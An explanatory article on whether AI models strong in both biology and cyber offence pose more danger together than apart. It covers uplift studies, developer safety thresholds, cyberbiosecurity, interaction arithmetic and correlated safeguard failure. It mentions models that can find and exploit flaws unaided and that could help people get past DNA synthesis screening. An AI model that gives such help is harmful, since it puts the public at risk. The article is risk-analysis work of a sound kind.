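# Compound catastrophic risk from biological and cyber capabilities in AI

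## Biological and cyber capabilities, and why they are considered together

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can give serious help with both biology and breaking into computer systems. Governments and AI developers worry about each ability on its own, because the first could let more people make a biological weapon and the second could let more people attack the systems that societies depend on. Compound risk is the possibility that the two abilities together create more danger than the sum of what each adds alone. The idea is somewhat plausible because laboratories, makers of synthetic DNA and hospitals all rely on computers, and a breach of their security can have biological effects. How much danger the combination adds is unsettled.

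### What the two capabilities are

A model's biological capability is its ability to help with biological work that someone could misuse to cause mass harm. Most of that help looks like ordinary science, such as explaining a method, working out why an experiment failed, or analysing genetic data. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are already good at it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

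Biological AI models are more specialised. Developers train them on biological data such as genomes or proteins, and scientists use them to predict how molecules behave or to design new ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers have used such models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. It also cautions that designing a protein, writing a genome and growing a viable organism are separate achievements, and that no published study has shown a working, AI-designed new human pathogen. General and specialised models also increasingly work together. An AI agent, a model that plans, uses tools and carries out many steps with little human direction, can run specialised biological software for a user who could not run it alone.

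Cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or to help someone do so. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, with no human help. Defenders need this skill too, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

An important difference between the domains is that cyber work happens inside computers, so a model with the right tools can do much of it directly. Biological work eventually requires a laboratory, where materials, equipment and hands-on skill still matter a great deal.

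### Uplift, and why safety frameworks track both domains

A model's knowledge is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because a user may be able to get the same help elsewhere. Analysts therefore ask about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. If 20 in 100 people finish a task with a search engine and 30 in 100 finish it with a new model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. If the comparison group used last year's model instead and 28 in 100 finished, the uplift would be only 2 points.

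Measured uplift therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that a shared one is often difficult to establish. OpenAI's framework measures biological help against the tools available in 2021, while most other developers' biological thresholds use some version of "other available resources", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Measured uplift can grow as models improve if the baseline is fixed, but if the baseline moves with the available tools, a powerful model can look harmless because its competitors are just as powerful.

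An uplift study compares people who have access to a model with people who do not. In biology, researchers mostly cannot ask volunteers to attempt the dangerous task, for legal and safety reasons, so they substitute a harmless one that requires similar skills. In a randomised study of 153 people that Chan and colleagues describe, language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though the novices made modest gains on steps toward completing them. On eight sets of computer-based biological tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two results come from studies with different designs, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. The laboratory result also concerns models that are now well behind the best. Across the literature, however, they find that uplift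 has generally been larger on digital tasks than on physical ones.

Developers try to catch this kind of uplift through safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards a model's capabilities require before the company trains it further or releases it. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of capability at which the developer must assess the model further or strengthen its safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, compares 12 companies' policies, ten of which name both biological and cyber threats. (Naver's entry mentions biochemical weapons but not cyberattack, and Cohere's mentions malware but not biology.) Zhang reports that by April 2026 nearly all published frameworks set triggers for offensive cyber capability and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, four types that companies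 often treat as one category.

Biological and cyber capabilities are considered together partly because both could cause harm on the scale the frameworks address, such as mass casualties and very large financial losses. They also raise a similar problem of expertise. In both fields, a shortage of skilled people has limited how many could do great damage, and a model that supplies skill loosens that limit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that an international group of experts warned in April 2026 that better AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe something similar in computer crime, where underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers. Leaving the dangerous knowledge out of a model would also cost developers money, because drug researchers and security engineers pay for it.

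Since 2025, the same general models have reached high levels in both domains. Several developers released models with extra biological safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In May 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant "High" both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, according to the Oribos news item *Instant Model's High-Risk Classification Sets New Safety Standard* (2026). Four months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed another general model, GPT-6 Astra, at "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its scale. With suitable tools and access, that model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. As recently as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks on their own. When OpenAI first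 published its framework in December 2023, no model was close to these levels in either domain.

### How biology came to depend on software

People do a very large part of the work in a modern laboratory on computers, which matters if models help most with that part of biology. *Evaluating laboratory cyberbiosecurity capacity in Morocco*, an October 2026 study, lists the ordinary components: databases that track samples and results, networked instruments, cloud storage, and automated machines for reading and for making DNA. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a systematic review (Elgabry and Johnson, 2024), adds communication networks and supply chains. A researcher who needs a particular piece of DNA can design it in software and order it from a company. According to *DNA Has Gone Digital*, an essay reprinted by Scientific American, it is not unusual for researchers never to confirm that a sample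 matches the digital sequence they expected.

Biosafety concerns accidents in legitimate work, and biosecurity concerns the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents. Both developed around protecting physical samples, through measures such as locking freezers and controlling who enters the room. These measures do not address cyber risks, and Jean Peccoud, a synthetic biologist at Colorado State University, told Biocompare in *Cyberbiosecurity and the Need to Protect Life Science Assets* that most projects now have "a cyber dimension".

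Some automated laboratories, called cloud laboratories, let customers design an experiment on their own computers and submit it over the internet for robots and on-site staff to carry out. Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, point out that harmful work in a conventional laboratory would require someone to handle the equipment in person. In an automated one, safety depends partly on who controls the software. They propose classifying automated laboratories by "latent capability", meaning what a facility could produce if an intruder had full control of it. Existing rules are based on what a facility knowingly handles.

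Smith and colleagues also interviewed 21 people, including operators of automated laboratories, and concluded that most current facilities could not do serious harm even if compromised. They consider this judgement significantly uncertain, and nobody has formally evaluated the facilities for this risk. On present evidence, biology already depends on computer security, but the gravest danger from automated laboratories comes mostly from capabilities they may gain in the future.

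### The history of cyberbiosecurity

Cyberbiosecurity means protecting biological laboratories, data, devices and supply chains from cyberattack, and protecting people from the biological effects of such attacks. Work on the subject predates the term. In 2014 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the FBI and a United Nations crime research institute published a report on the security of large biological data sets, and over the next two years the US National Academies held workshops for the FBI on protecting the biological economy.

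The word "cyberbiosecurity" reached a wider public in December 2017, when Peccoud and colleagues published a short paper in *Trends in Biotechnology*. *DNA Has Gone Digital*, an essay for general readers by two of the same researchers, used Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant, to raise the question of what would happen if such damage had biological consequences. The essay described the threat as running in both directions, since someone might attack a laboratory's machinery through its computers or use software and databases to design or reconstruct a pathogen.

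In April 2018, Murch, So and colleagues published a formal definition of cyberbiosecurity in *Cyberbiosecurity: An Emerging New Discipline*. They wrote that experts in biosecurity and in cybersecurity were generally unaware of each other's work, and they proposed a new discipline to join the two fields. Their definition covers vulnerability to surveillance, intrusion and malicious activity wherever the life sciences meet computing, supply chains and infrastructure, together with the measures against it, for the sake of "security, competitiveness and resilience". Because it includes "competitiveness", the definition is broad enough to cover the theft of trade secrets that endanger nobody's health. Murch and colleagues called the definition initial and expected others to revise it.

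Definitions of cyberbiosecurity vary. *Cyberbiosecurity: A Call for Cooperation* (Richardson, Connell and colleagues, 2019) centred the field on the destruction, misuse or exploitation of anything valuable where the life sciences and the digital world meet. *Mapping the Cyberbiosecurity Enterprise* (Murch and DiEuliis, 2019) placed it within biosecurity. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defined it more narrowly, as practices that address digital threats to biosafety and biosecurity. *The National Security Implications of Cyberbiosecurity*, from the same early period, contains what looks like a first version of the compound-risk idea, that combining biology and computing multiplies the possibilities for "new, combined threats". In *It's time to talk cyberbiosecurity*, Peccoud acknowledged to Innovators Magazine that the boundaries were "very much in flux". Some colleagues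 included the ordinary physical security of a life-science building in the field.

Tia Pope of North Carolina A&T State University tried to set the boundary of the field in *Defining Cyberbiosecurity by Biological Consequence*, a 2026 position paper for an IEEE workshop. Pope found 59 relevant publications among 1,140 search results and classed about 90% of them as conceptual pieces or reviews. Few included formal criteria for what belonged to the field. Pope proposed a yes-or-no rule under which a system in any sector belongs if disrupting it digitally can produce measurable biological consequences.

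The rule would presumably exclude stolen patient records, a standard example in the earlier papers, unless the theft affected someone's health. It also starts from the disruption of a computer system, so it would seem to exclude a person who used an AI model to design a pathogen without breaking into any system. Compound risk therefore overlaps with cyberbiosecurity but is not the same subject. Pope's count of the literature may matter more than the definition, because it shows that most writing in the field argues about what could happen and little of it measures anything.

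### Where the domains meet

Discussions of combined biological and cyber risk often return to three settings. One is laboratories and drug factories, where computers control living material and the medicines made from it. Murch and colleagues studied a working plant that makes trial quantities of protein drugs. They examined its production process, supply chain, building, and information systems, including the links between those systems and machinery, and reported that vulnerabilities can exist throughout. They also thought that fairly simple measures would often reduce the risk considerably.

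Synthesis screening is the set of checks that makers of synthetic DNA and RNA run on each order and the customer placing it. Chan and colleagues regard it as the natural place for a safeguard, because synthesis turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule. An industry consortium wrote a common protocol for the checks. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that a White House policy issued in November 2026 requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers. Suppliers screen sequences with software, so this safeguard against biological misuse depends on the security of their computers as well as on sound biological knowledge.

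Health services are a less obvious case, since an attack on a hospital's computers need not involve a pathogen. In 2014 intruders gained access to millions of patient records at three major US health systems. Richardson and colleagues treat such data mainly as something to use or sell, but they add that disruption of digital diagnostic systems could lead to ineffective treatment. *Cyberbiosecurity in Action*, a 2026 conference paper, includes healthcare ransomware (malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays) among the incidents the field should study. Doctors in hospitals also detect and treat the victims of outbreaks, natural or deliberate, so the state of hospital computers affects how much harm an outbreak does.

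Is an AI model with strong biological and cyber capabilities more dangerous than the separate risks of each capability would suggest? If so, should safety frameworks add a conjunctive threshold, triggered when both capabilities appear together in one model, to the thresholds they already set for each? The added danger would not by itself show that a conjunctive threshold is needed, because a model that has crossed both separate thresholds may already have its developer's strongest safeguards.

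## When two capabilities do more than add up

Epidemiologists often need to know whether two hazards together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and their methods help make the same question about AI precise. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses figures from a study of smoking and asbestos in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone, and 4.5% with both. Asbestos alone added 0.56 percentage points and smoking alone added 0.84. If the two effects had only added up, people with both exposures would have had a risk of about 1.5%, three percentage points lower than their actual risk.

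Epidemiologists call this surplus additive interaction. Compound risk is the same idea applied to AI capabilities.

### Measuring the excess

Researchers often know only relative risks, meaning how many times as likely an outcome is in one group as in a group with neither exposure. They can still calculate the surplus, which they call the relative excess risk due to interaction:

relative excess risk = RR(both) − RR(A alone) − RR(B alone) + 1

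RR is relative risk. Each relative risk includes the background risk that everyone faces, so subtracting two of them removes the background once too often, and the formula adds 1 to correct for this. A result of zero means the effects add up exactly. A negative result means A and B together raise the risk by less than the sum of their separate effects, which can happen when they are two ways of achieving the same thing.

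Suppose capability A alone makes some harm three times as likely, capability B alone makes it twice as likely, and the two together make it eight times as likely. The relative excess risk is 8 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 4. These numbers, like all those for AI capabilities and safeguards that follow, are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

The 4 is a multiple of the background risk. *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis*, a paper on statistical methods, explains that multiplying this figure by the background risk gives the absolute risk due to interaction. If the background risk is 1 in 100, the interaction adds 4 cases in 100, but if it is 1 in a million, the interaction adds only 4 in a million. Nobody knows the background risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe with any precision, so even a reliable relative figure would leave the absolute risk very uncertain.

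### Adding or multiplying

There is another natural way to predict the combined effect, which is to multiply. If A triples a risk and B doubles it, one might expect the two together to make it six times as likely. The observed figure of 8 is still higher than expected, but the surplus is now 2 instead of 4. For some combined figures, the two methods disagree even about whether there is a surplus:

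| Relative risk with both | Compared with adding (expected 4) | Compared with multiplying (expected 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 less | 3 less |
| 4 | equal | 2 less |
| 5 | 1 more | 1 less |
| 6 | 2 more | equal |
| 8 | 4 more | 2 more |

Smoking and asbestos are a real case in which the additive and multiplicative scales give opposite results. Multiplying their separate relative risks predicts that people with both exposures are about 53 times as likely to get lung cancer as people with neither, but the actual figure was about 41. The combined effect was much larger than the sum of the separate effects and somewhat smaller than their product. VanderWeele and Knol point out that two factors that each have some effect must interact on at least one of these scales. Saying that biological and cyber capabilities "interact" is therefore nearly uninformative unless one also states what combined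 effect was expected.

The right scale depends on the decision. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups, so its effect is the same on the multiplicative scale. But a doctor with 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work favours the additive scale, partly because of its significance for public health. The same reasoning applies to catastrophic risk, where governments and developers care about how much harm to expect.

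The additive scale sets a low bar for interaction, however. Another of VanderWeele and Knol's examples is a disease that develops only if two independent stages both occur, each with a 1% chance. One exposure raises the chance of the early stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the late stage to 5%. Neither exposure affects the other's stage. The risk of disease is 0.01% with no exposure, 0.02% or 0.05% with one, and 0.10% with both. The relative excess risk is 10 − 2 − 5 + 1 = 4, exactly as in the invented AI case, even though the exposures don't interact biologically. Multiplying the separate relative risks, 2 and 5, gives the combined relative risk of 10. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, accordingly treats the multiplicative model as the appropriate one for understanding a process with sequential stages.

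Any catastrophe that requires several steps would behave similarly if the two capabilities helped with different steps. The extra harm would not require synergy. In the invented case, the rise from 4 to 6 could come entirely from each capability helping with its own step, and only the rise from 6 to 8 would require one capability to make the other more effective. A developer could predict the 6 by testing the capabilities separately and multiplying the results, but would have to test them together to discover the 8.

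A large excess can also be evidence about causes. If the relative excess risk is above 2 and no hidden factor explains it, some people must have had the outcome only because both factors were present. VanderWeele and Knol apply this test to diarrhoeal disease. Compared with people who had neither infection, those with rotavirus alone were 2.63 times as likely to have the disease, those with the parasite *Giardia* alone 1.13 times, and those with both 10.72 times. The relative excess risk was about 8, so the data pass the test. But the example with two independent stages also passes, so passing does not show that two factors affect each other directly. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a widely used set of guidelines, similarly warns that neither adding nor multiplying points to a particular biological mechanism.

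Hidden factors would seriously complicate any such comparison of AI models. A model that is strong in both biology and cybersecurity is probably also better at planning, using tools and correcting its own mistakes. If people did more harm with that model than with weaker ones, the difference might come from its general ability rather than from the combination of biology and cyber skills. There are also no AI-assisted catastrophes to count, whereas epidemiologists have thousands of cancer cases. For now, the formula is mainly useful for making claims about compound risk that are specific enough to debate.

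### Safeguards that fail together

The same issue arises with safeguards. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and harm occurs only when both fail, 1% of attempts get through, as long as the failures are independent. Often they are not, because of what engineers call common-cause failure. For example, two alarms may share a power supply, or one engineer may have made the same mistake in both.

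The usual way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that take out the whole group. Beta is the fraction that take out the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) credits the model to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems.

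Suppose beta is 20% for the two safeguards. Each safeguard's 10% failure rate then consists of 2 percentage points from the shared cause and 8 from its own causes. The shared cause defeats both safeguards in 2% of cases, and separate failures coincide in another 0.64% (0.08 × 0.08). Both safeguards therefore fail in about 2.6% of cases, more than two and a half times the 1% expected if their failures were independent. The shared cause accounts for about three-quarters of these joint failures.

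A beta of 20% is high for well-designed backup systems, which Lagos and Ávila say usually have a beta of 1% to 10%. They label 20% "poorly separated". With a beta of 5%, the two safeguards would fail together in about 1.4% of cases.

Improving each safeguard separately helps less when some of their failures share a cause. If two safeguards each failed 1% of the time, independently of each other, both would fail in 0.01% of cases. With a beta of 20%, meaning that a fifth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that also defeats the other, both would fail in about 0.21% of cases, roughly 20 times as often. As the individual safeguards improve, shared causes account for a larger proportion of the remaining risk.

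Shared weaknesses matter even more when there are many safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. They also compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions in which such techniques might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover safeguards such as DNA order screening.

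*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a related concern about software that AI models write, defend and test, because models trained in similar ways are likely to miss the same flaws. But how often two safeguards fail together is a fairly weak guide to how often a large set of them would. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of common-cause failure that gave identical results for every pair of components, with a beta of 20%. In systems of 30 components, the average number that failed together at the first failure ranged from 1.24 to 6, depending on the failure model.

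These methods were also developed for accidents, such as a power cut that disables two alarms. A person trying to defeat both alarms might look for a weakness they share, so an estimate of beta from accidental failures is likely to be too low for deliberate misuse.

### The bottleneck argument

Two capabilities may also add little together, because something else limits the outcome. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described a cause as a set of components that together are enough to produce an effect. *The causal pie model* paraphrases his example of the lights in a house, which need bulbs, wiring, a switch, a grid and a source of power. If any one is missing, there is no light, so a better bulb doesn't help in a power cut. Practical laboratory skill might limit biological misuse in the same way. If few people have it, making the other steps easier might change little.

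How much a bottleneck limits compound risk depends on the kind of bottleneck. It may be a hard ceiling that neither capability raises. For example, a process might have three stages that can handle 10, 10 and 12 units a month. Capability A raises one 10-unit stage to 100, and capability B does the same for the other. Either capability alone leaves output at 10, because the stage it did not improve still limits output. Together they raise output to 12, the third stage's limit. Without that stage, output would have risen to 100, so the ceiling reduces the excess over the capabilities' separate effects from 90 units a month to 2.

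A bottleneck may instead be a step that people can complete but usually fail. Suppose that success requires three steps, with chances of 10%, 10% and 1%. Capability A raises one of the 10% chances to 30%, and capability B raises the other to 20%. The overall chance goes from 0.01% to 0.06%, and the additive excess is 0.02 percentage points. If the hard step were certain to succeed, the overall chance would go from 1% to 6%, and the excess would be 2 points. The hard step makes the overall chance a hundred times smaller, but the two capabilities together multiply it by six either way. This kind of bottleneck is therefore a good reason to think that the total risk is low, but not that the combination adds little compared with its parts.

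The argument is also weaker for groups that already have the laboratory skill. They do not face the bottleneck, so a novice's limits are a poor guide to what the combination would do for an expert. The hard step can also become easier. If better AI assistance or more automation raised the chance of completing it from 1% to 10%, every risk in the example, including the excess, would become ten times as large. Analysts who test only two capabilities could miss such a change. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends the additive method to three or more factors, which would in principle let analysts include practical skill as well.

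These ideas are difficult to apply to real biological risk. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) treats that risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence, and divides the probability into a chain of steps with different limiting factors. On this account, AI increases the risk if it raises either the probability or the consequence without lowering the other by more. But the data needed to quantify the steps do not exist, so assessments rely on expert judgement. Laboratory studies of people using AI models can reduce the uncertainty for particular tasks, but not for the whole chain.

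### Three forms of combination

People can mean at least three things when they say that biological and cyber capabilities combine. One capability might weaken the safeguards against misuse of the other. One harm might make it harder to respond to another. Or one person or model might simply have both capabilities. Researchers make a similar distinction about epidemics that occur together. *Testing syndemic models along pathways to psychotic spectrum disorder* describes Tsai's three models, in which epidemics cause each other, epidemics worsen each other's effects, or one epidemic leads to the next. Each model has different implications for prevention.

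The case that two capabilities do more than add up is simplest when one weakens a safeguard against the other. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If one capability triples the number of such attempts, and the other doubles the safeguard's failure rate from 10% to 20%, six times as many attempts get through. Adding the separate effects would predict four times as many.

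For this to happen, the safeguard must currently be stopping people who would otherwise succeed, and it must depend on computers that the cyber capability could realistically compromise. There must also be no independent check that catches what the safeguard misses. The people who get past it must then be able to complete the remaining steps, which is where the bottleneck argument applies. A poor safeguard leaves less room for the two capabilities to do more than add up. If it already fails 80% of the time, its failure rate can rise by a factor of at most 1.25, and the relative excess in the example falls from 2 to at most 0.5. The total risk is still higher, because the safeguard stops so little. If cyber capability helps a safeguard's defenders more than its attackers, the combination could be less dangerous than the sum.

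When one harm worsens the response to another, the two do more damage together than they would separately. Suppose harm A alone does 10 units of damage and harm B alone does 5, for a total of 15. If B disrupts the response to A, so that A does 16 units, the total is 21 and the excess is 6. This happens only if the harms overlap in time and place and the response has too little spare capacity to absorb the disruption.

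The expected extra damage from two harms happening together depends heavily on how likely they are to coincide. If each harm has an independent 1% chance of happening in a given year, both happen in only one year in 10,000. The expected extra damage is 0.0006 units a year, compared with 0.15 units from the two harms separately. If the harms always happen together, the expected extra damage is 0.06 units a year, a hundred times as much. A frightening description of two simultaneous disasters is therefore weak evidence of a large compound risk, unless there is reason to expect them to coincide.

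Neither of these forms requires a single AI model to have both capabilities, because a person could use one model for biology and another for cybersecurity. The excess risk depends on which capabilities people can obtain at all. Keeping the capabilities in separate models would reduce it only if using two models were substantially harder than using one.

Having both capabilities does not by itself make a model more dangerous than the sum of the two. If a model adds 2 units of expected harm through biology and 1 unit through unrelated cyberattacks, it adds 3 units in total, which is more than either capability would add alone.

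Putting both capabilities behind protections that share a weakness increases expected harm only if losing both safeguards at once is worse than losing each on a separate occasion. Suppose one safeguard covers biological misuse, another covers cyber misuse, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 1% of the time and at least one fails 19% of the time. If 20% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause (a beta of 20%), the chance that both fail rises to about 2.6%, but the chance that at least one fails drops to about 17.4%. The average number of failures stays the same.

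Having both capabilities in a single model therefore matters only if it allows something that separate models do not. For example, an AI agent might carry a task across both fields without the delays and misunderstandings that arise when specialists hand work to each other. The fair comparison is between a person with the combined model and the same person with two separate models, each equally strong in its own field. If the two separate models make a harm six times as likely and the combined model makes it eight times as likely, the increase from six to eight times comes from having both capabilities in one model.

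## What threat analyses and expert judgement conclude

Analysts have published many warnings about AI and biology and many about AI and cyberattack, but few about the two together. Several prominent recent assessments list both dangers but include no analysis of whether either makes the other worse. The analyses that do connect them mostly concern protecting biology from hackers rather than what a capable AI model might add to the threat.

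### Two dangers on one list

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave an annual speech on threats to the country. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that he described AI as "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders". He said the greatest concern about its misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) took its headline from the same warning. The Reuters summary lists these as separate points and does not suggest that terrorists might use a cyberattack to obtain a biological weapon or to hamper the response to one.

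McCallum had firmer evidence for some of these points than for others. MI5 has already caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, but EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that the biological outcome McCallum feared had not yet occurred. MI5 may well have intelligence it cannot publish, so outsiders can't tell how much of the warning comes from secret evidence and how much from reasoning about what AI could do. In 2026 the agency set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. The institute has cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real-world work.

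Two days after the speech, Harvard's Belfer Center published a study with a more explicit method, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone wrong and work backwards to the likely causes. Casper and colleagues assume an AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack and use current evidence to ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might have contributed to it. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

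Falsifiable predictions are rare in this field and better than general warnings. But these nine concern how the first major attack may happen, so they could all be right even if such an attack is very unlikely, and nobody can fully check them until one occurs. The first attack will probably also be one of the easier ones to carry out, so it might reveal little about rarer attacks that need both biological and cyber skill.

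Focusing on mistakes helps in thinking about compound risk because one mistake can affect both domains. For example, a developer that releases a general model with weak safeguards exposes its biological and cyber capabilities together. This adds compound risk only if the two exposures cause more harm together than they would separately.

In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Belfer Center report from August, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) use the word "bioconvergence" for the merging of biology, AI, bioengineering and digital infrastructure. They consulted scholars, current and former officials and company executives, and a core group of experts advised them throughout. They judge that capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to others because AI helps with biological knowledge and design, DNA synthesis and sequencing have become cheaper, and laboratory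 work can be automated.

The definition of bioconvergence includes digital infrastructure, but none of the report's chapter titles mentions cyberattack. The chapters cover prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. Cyberattack could affect each of these stages, since disease monitoring, drug production and hospital care all run on computers. The Belfer Center describes the recommendations as a holistic approach to AI-enabled biological risks, and they extend to American dependence on China for drug ingredients and manufacturing.

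### What biosecurity experts agree on

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* with an international forum on AI and biology. Its more than 40 signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and Anjali Gopal of the AI developer Anthropic. The statement gives reasons but no new data. The signatories expect AI to make biological misuse easier for more people and to increase the harm that a skilled group could do. They think that without sufficient guardrails, someone might be able within the next few years to design pathogens more dangerous than those in nature, though they call the timeline uncertain.

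The signatories also warn that AI could weaken defences against biological attack, including disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and synthesis screening. This resembles the form of compound risk in which one capability weakens a safeguard against another, but the statement does not mention cyberattack. It describes a danger that biological capability alone could defeat these defences.

If so, the case for compound risk becomes weaker in one respect. In the earlier example of a safeguard that stops 90% of attempts, one capability tripled the attempts and the other doubled the failure rate, for a relative excess risk of 2. If the first capability is biological and can also defeat the safeguard completely, then on its own it causes 30 times as many attempts to get through, because there are three times as many and none are stopped. Adding cyber capability leaves that figure at 30,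 because there is no safeguard left to weaken, so the relative excess risk is 30 − 30 − 2 + 1 = −1. The total danger is much higher than before, but the combination no longer contributes to it. Experts' fear that AI will help people design their way past screening is therefore a reason to worry more about biological capability and somewhat less about the combination.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a discussion among more than 50 experts from universities, companies and government, held in Washington in June 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, co-hosted and funded the event, and one of its staff wrote the background paper on how to frame the risks. The published findings attribute views to "several" or "many" participants without giving numbers.

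The participants broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk. They were less sure how fast better AI would turn into practical ability, because work in biology still requires hands-on skill and is limited by unpredictable experiments and patchy data. The report concludes that "many of the most consequential risk pathways remain speculative".

Old evidence was part of the difficulty. One participant pointed out that the research influencing policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and had used models from 2022. The background paper cited an exercise from 2023–24 in which RAND, a research organisation, found that language models made no statistically significant difference to the quality of plans for a biological attack. That result is very weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. Participants warned against assuming that impressive answers from a model amount to real-world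 capability, or that the present bottlenecks will last.

Several participants observed that biological capability often comes from a whole system, in which a user links tools together or moves between AI models. A test of one model could miss that capability. The findings do not discuss cyberattack, but such a test could also miss what a person might do with one model for biology and another for hacking.

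Participants also favoured layered defences, including model safeguards, synthesis screening, monitoring and emergency preparation. But if several layers rely on software with similar flaws, an attacker with strong cyber capability might get through more than one at a time.

Further study has not made experts more certain. According to a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026), experts at a 2024 meeting were relatively clear about the dangers from state weapons programmes, accidents and malicious groups. At a similar meeting in April 2026, the same dangers remained, but experts were more aware of the uncertainties.

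### What a useful forecast would have to ask

The findings of the Washington discussion include no numerical forecasts, which would be easier to check than words such as "speculative". A forecast of AI-related biological risk, even one by many experts, would be of limited use here because it would not separate the effect of cyber capability from everything else.

To estimate compound risk, forecasters would have to give four probabilities for the same harm: with neither capability widely available, with biological capability alone, with cyber capability alone, and with both. Suppose their typical answers for the next ten years were 1%, 2%, 1.5% and 3.5%. (These figures, like the others in this section's arithmetic, are invented.) The excess, meaning the risk that both capabilities add together beyond the sum of what each adds alone, would be 3.5 − 2 − 1.5 + 1, or 1 percentage point.

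An excess calculated from four guesses is unreliable. It disappears if the last answer should have been 2.5%, and an error of one percentage point is small for a forecast about an event that has never happened. An error that scales all four answers equally is less serious, because it changes the size of the excess but not whether there is one. If all four probabilities were twice as high as they should be, for example, the excess would be too. Asking the same people all four questions is therefore better than comparing separate surveys, because it keeps their general optimism or pessimism constant.

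To bear directly on a conjunctive threshold, the survey would also have to ask about one combined model and two equally strong separate ones.

### Analyses that join the domains

UNIDIR's paper on cyberbiosecurity (2025) describes the benefits of advanced computing for biological research and the main risks where the two fields meet. It relates these risks to the UN Secretary-General's 2023 *New Agenda for Peace*, which highlights the need for governments to prevent the weaponisation of emerging domains. The threats are from computer systems to biological safety, not the reverse, and most would exist without capable AI models.

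A 2025 paper on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website goes further and proposes changing international law so that the definition of a biological weapon covers digital systems and code designed to produce or activate biological agents for hostile purposes (NTI, 2025). It argues that "cyber-biothreats" fall into a grey area that weakens both the Biological Weapons Convention and the UN Security Council resolution meant to keep such weapons from non-state groups. The proposal gives little indication of how large the risk is, because a legal gap can be worth closing even if few people are ever likely to exploit it.

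*The National Security Implications of Cyberbiosecurity* has already urged governments to assess the joint risk. It also called for clear consequences for attackers and protection for legitimate sharing of scientific data, and found that the responsible parts of government and industry were not organised or funded well enough for the task.

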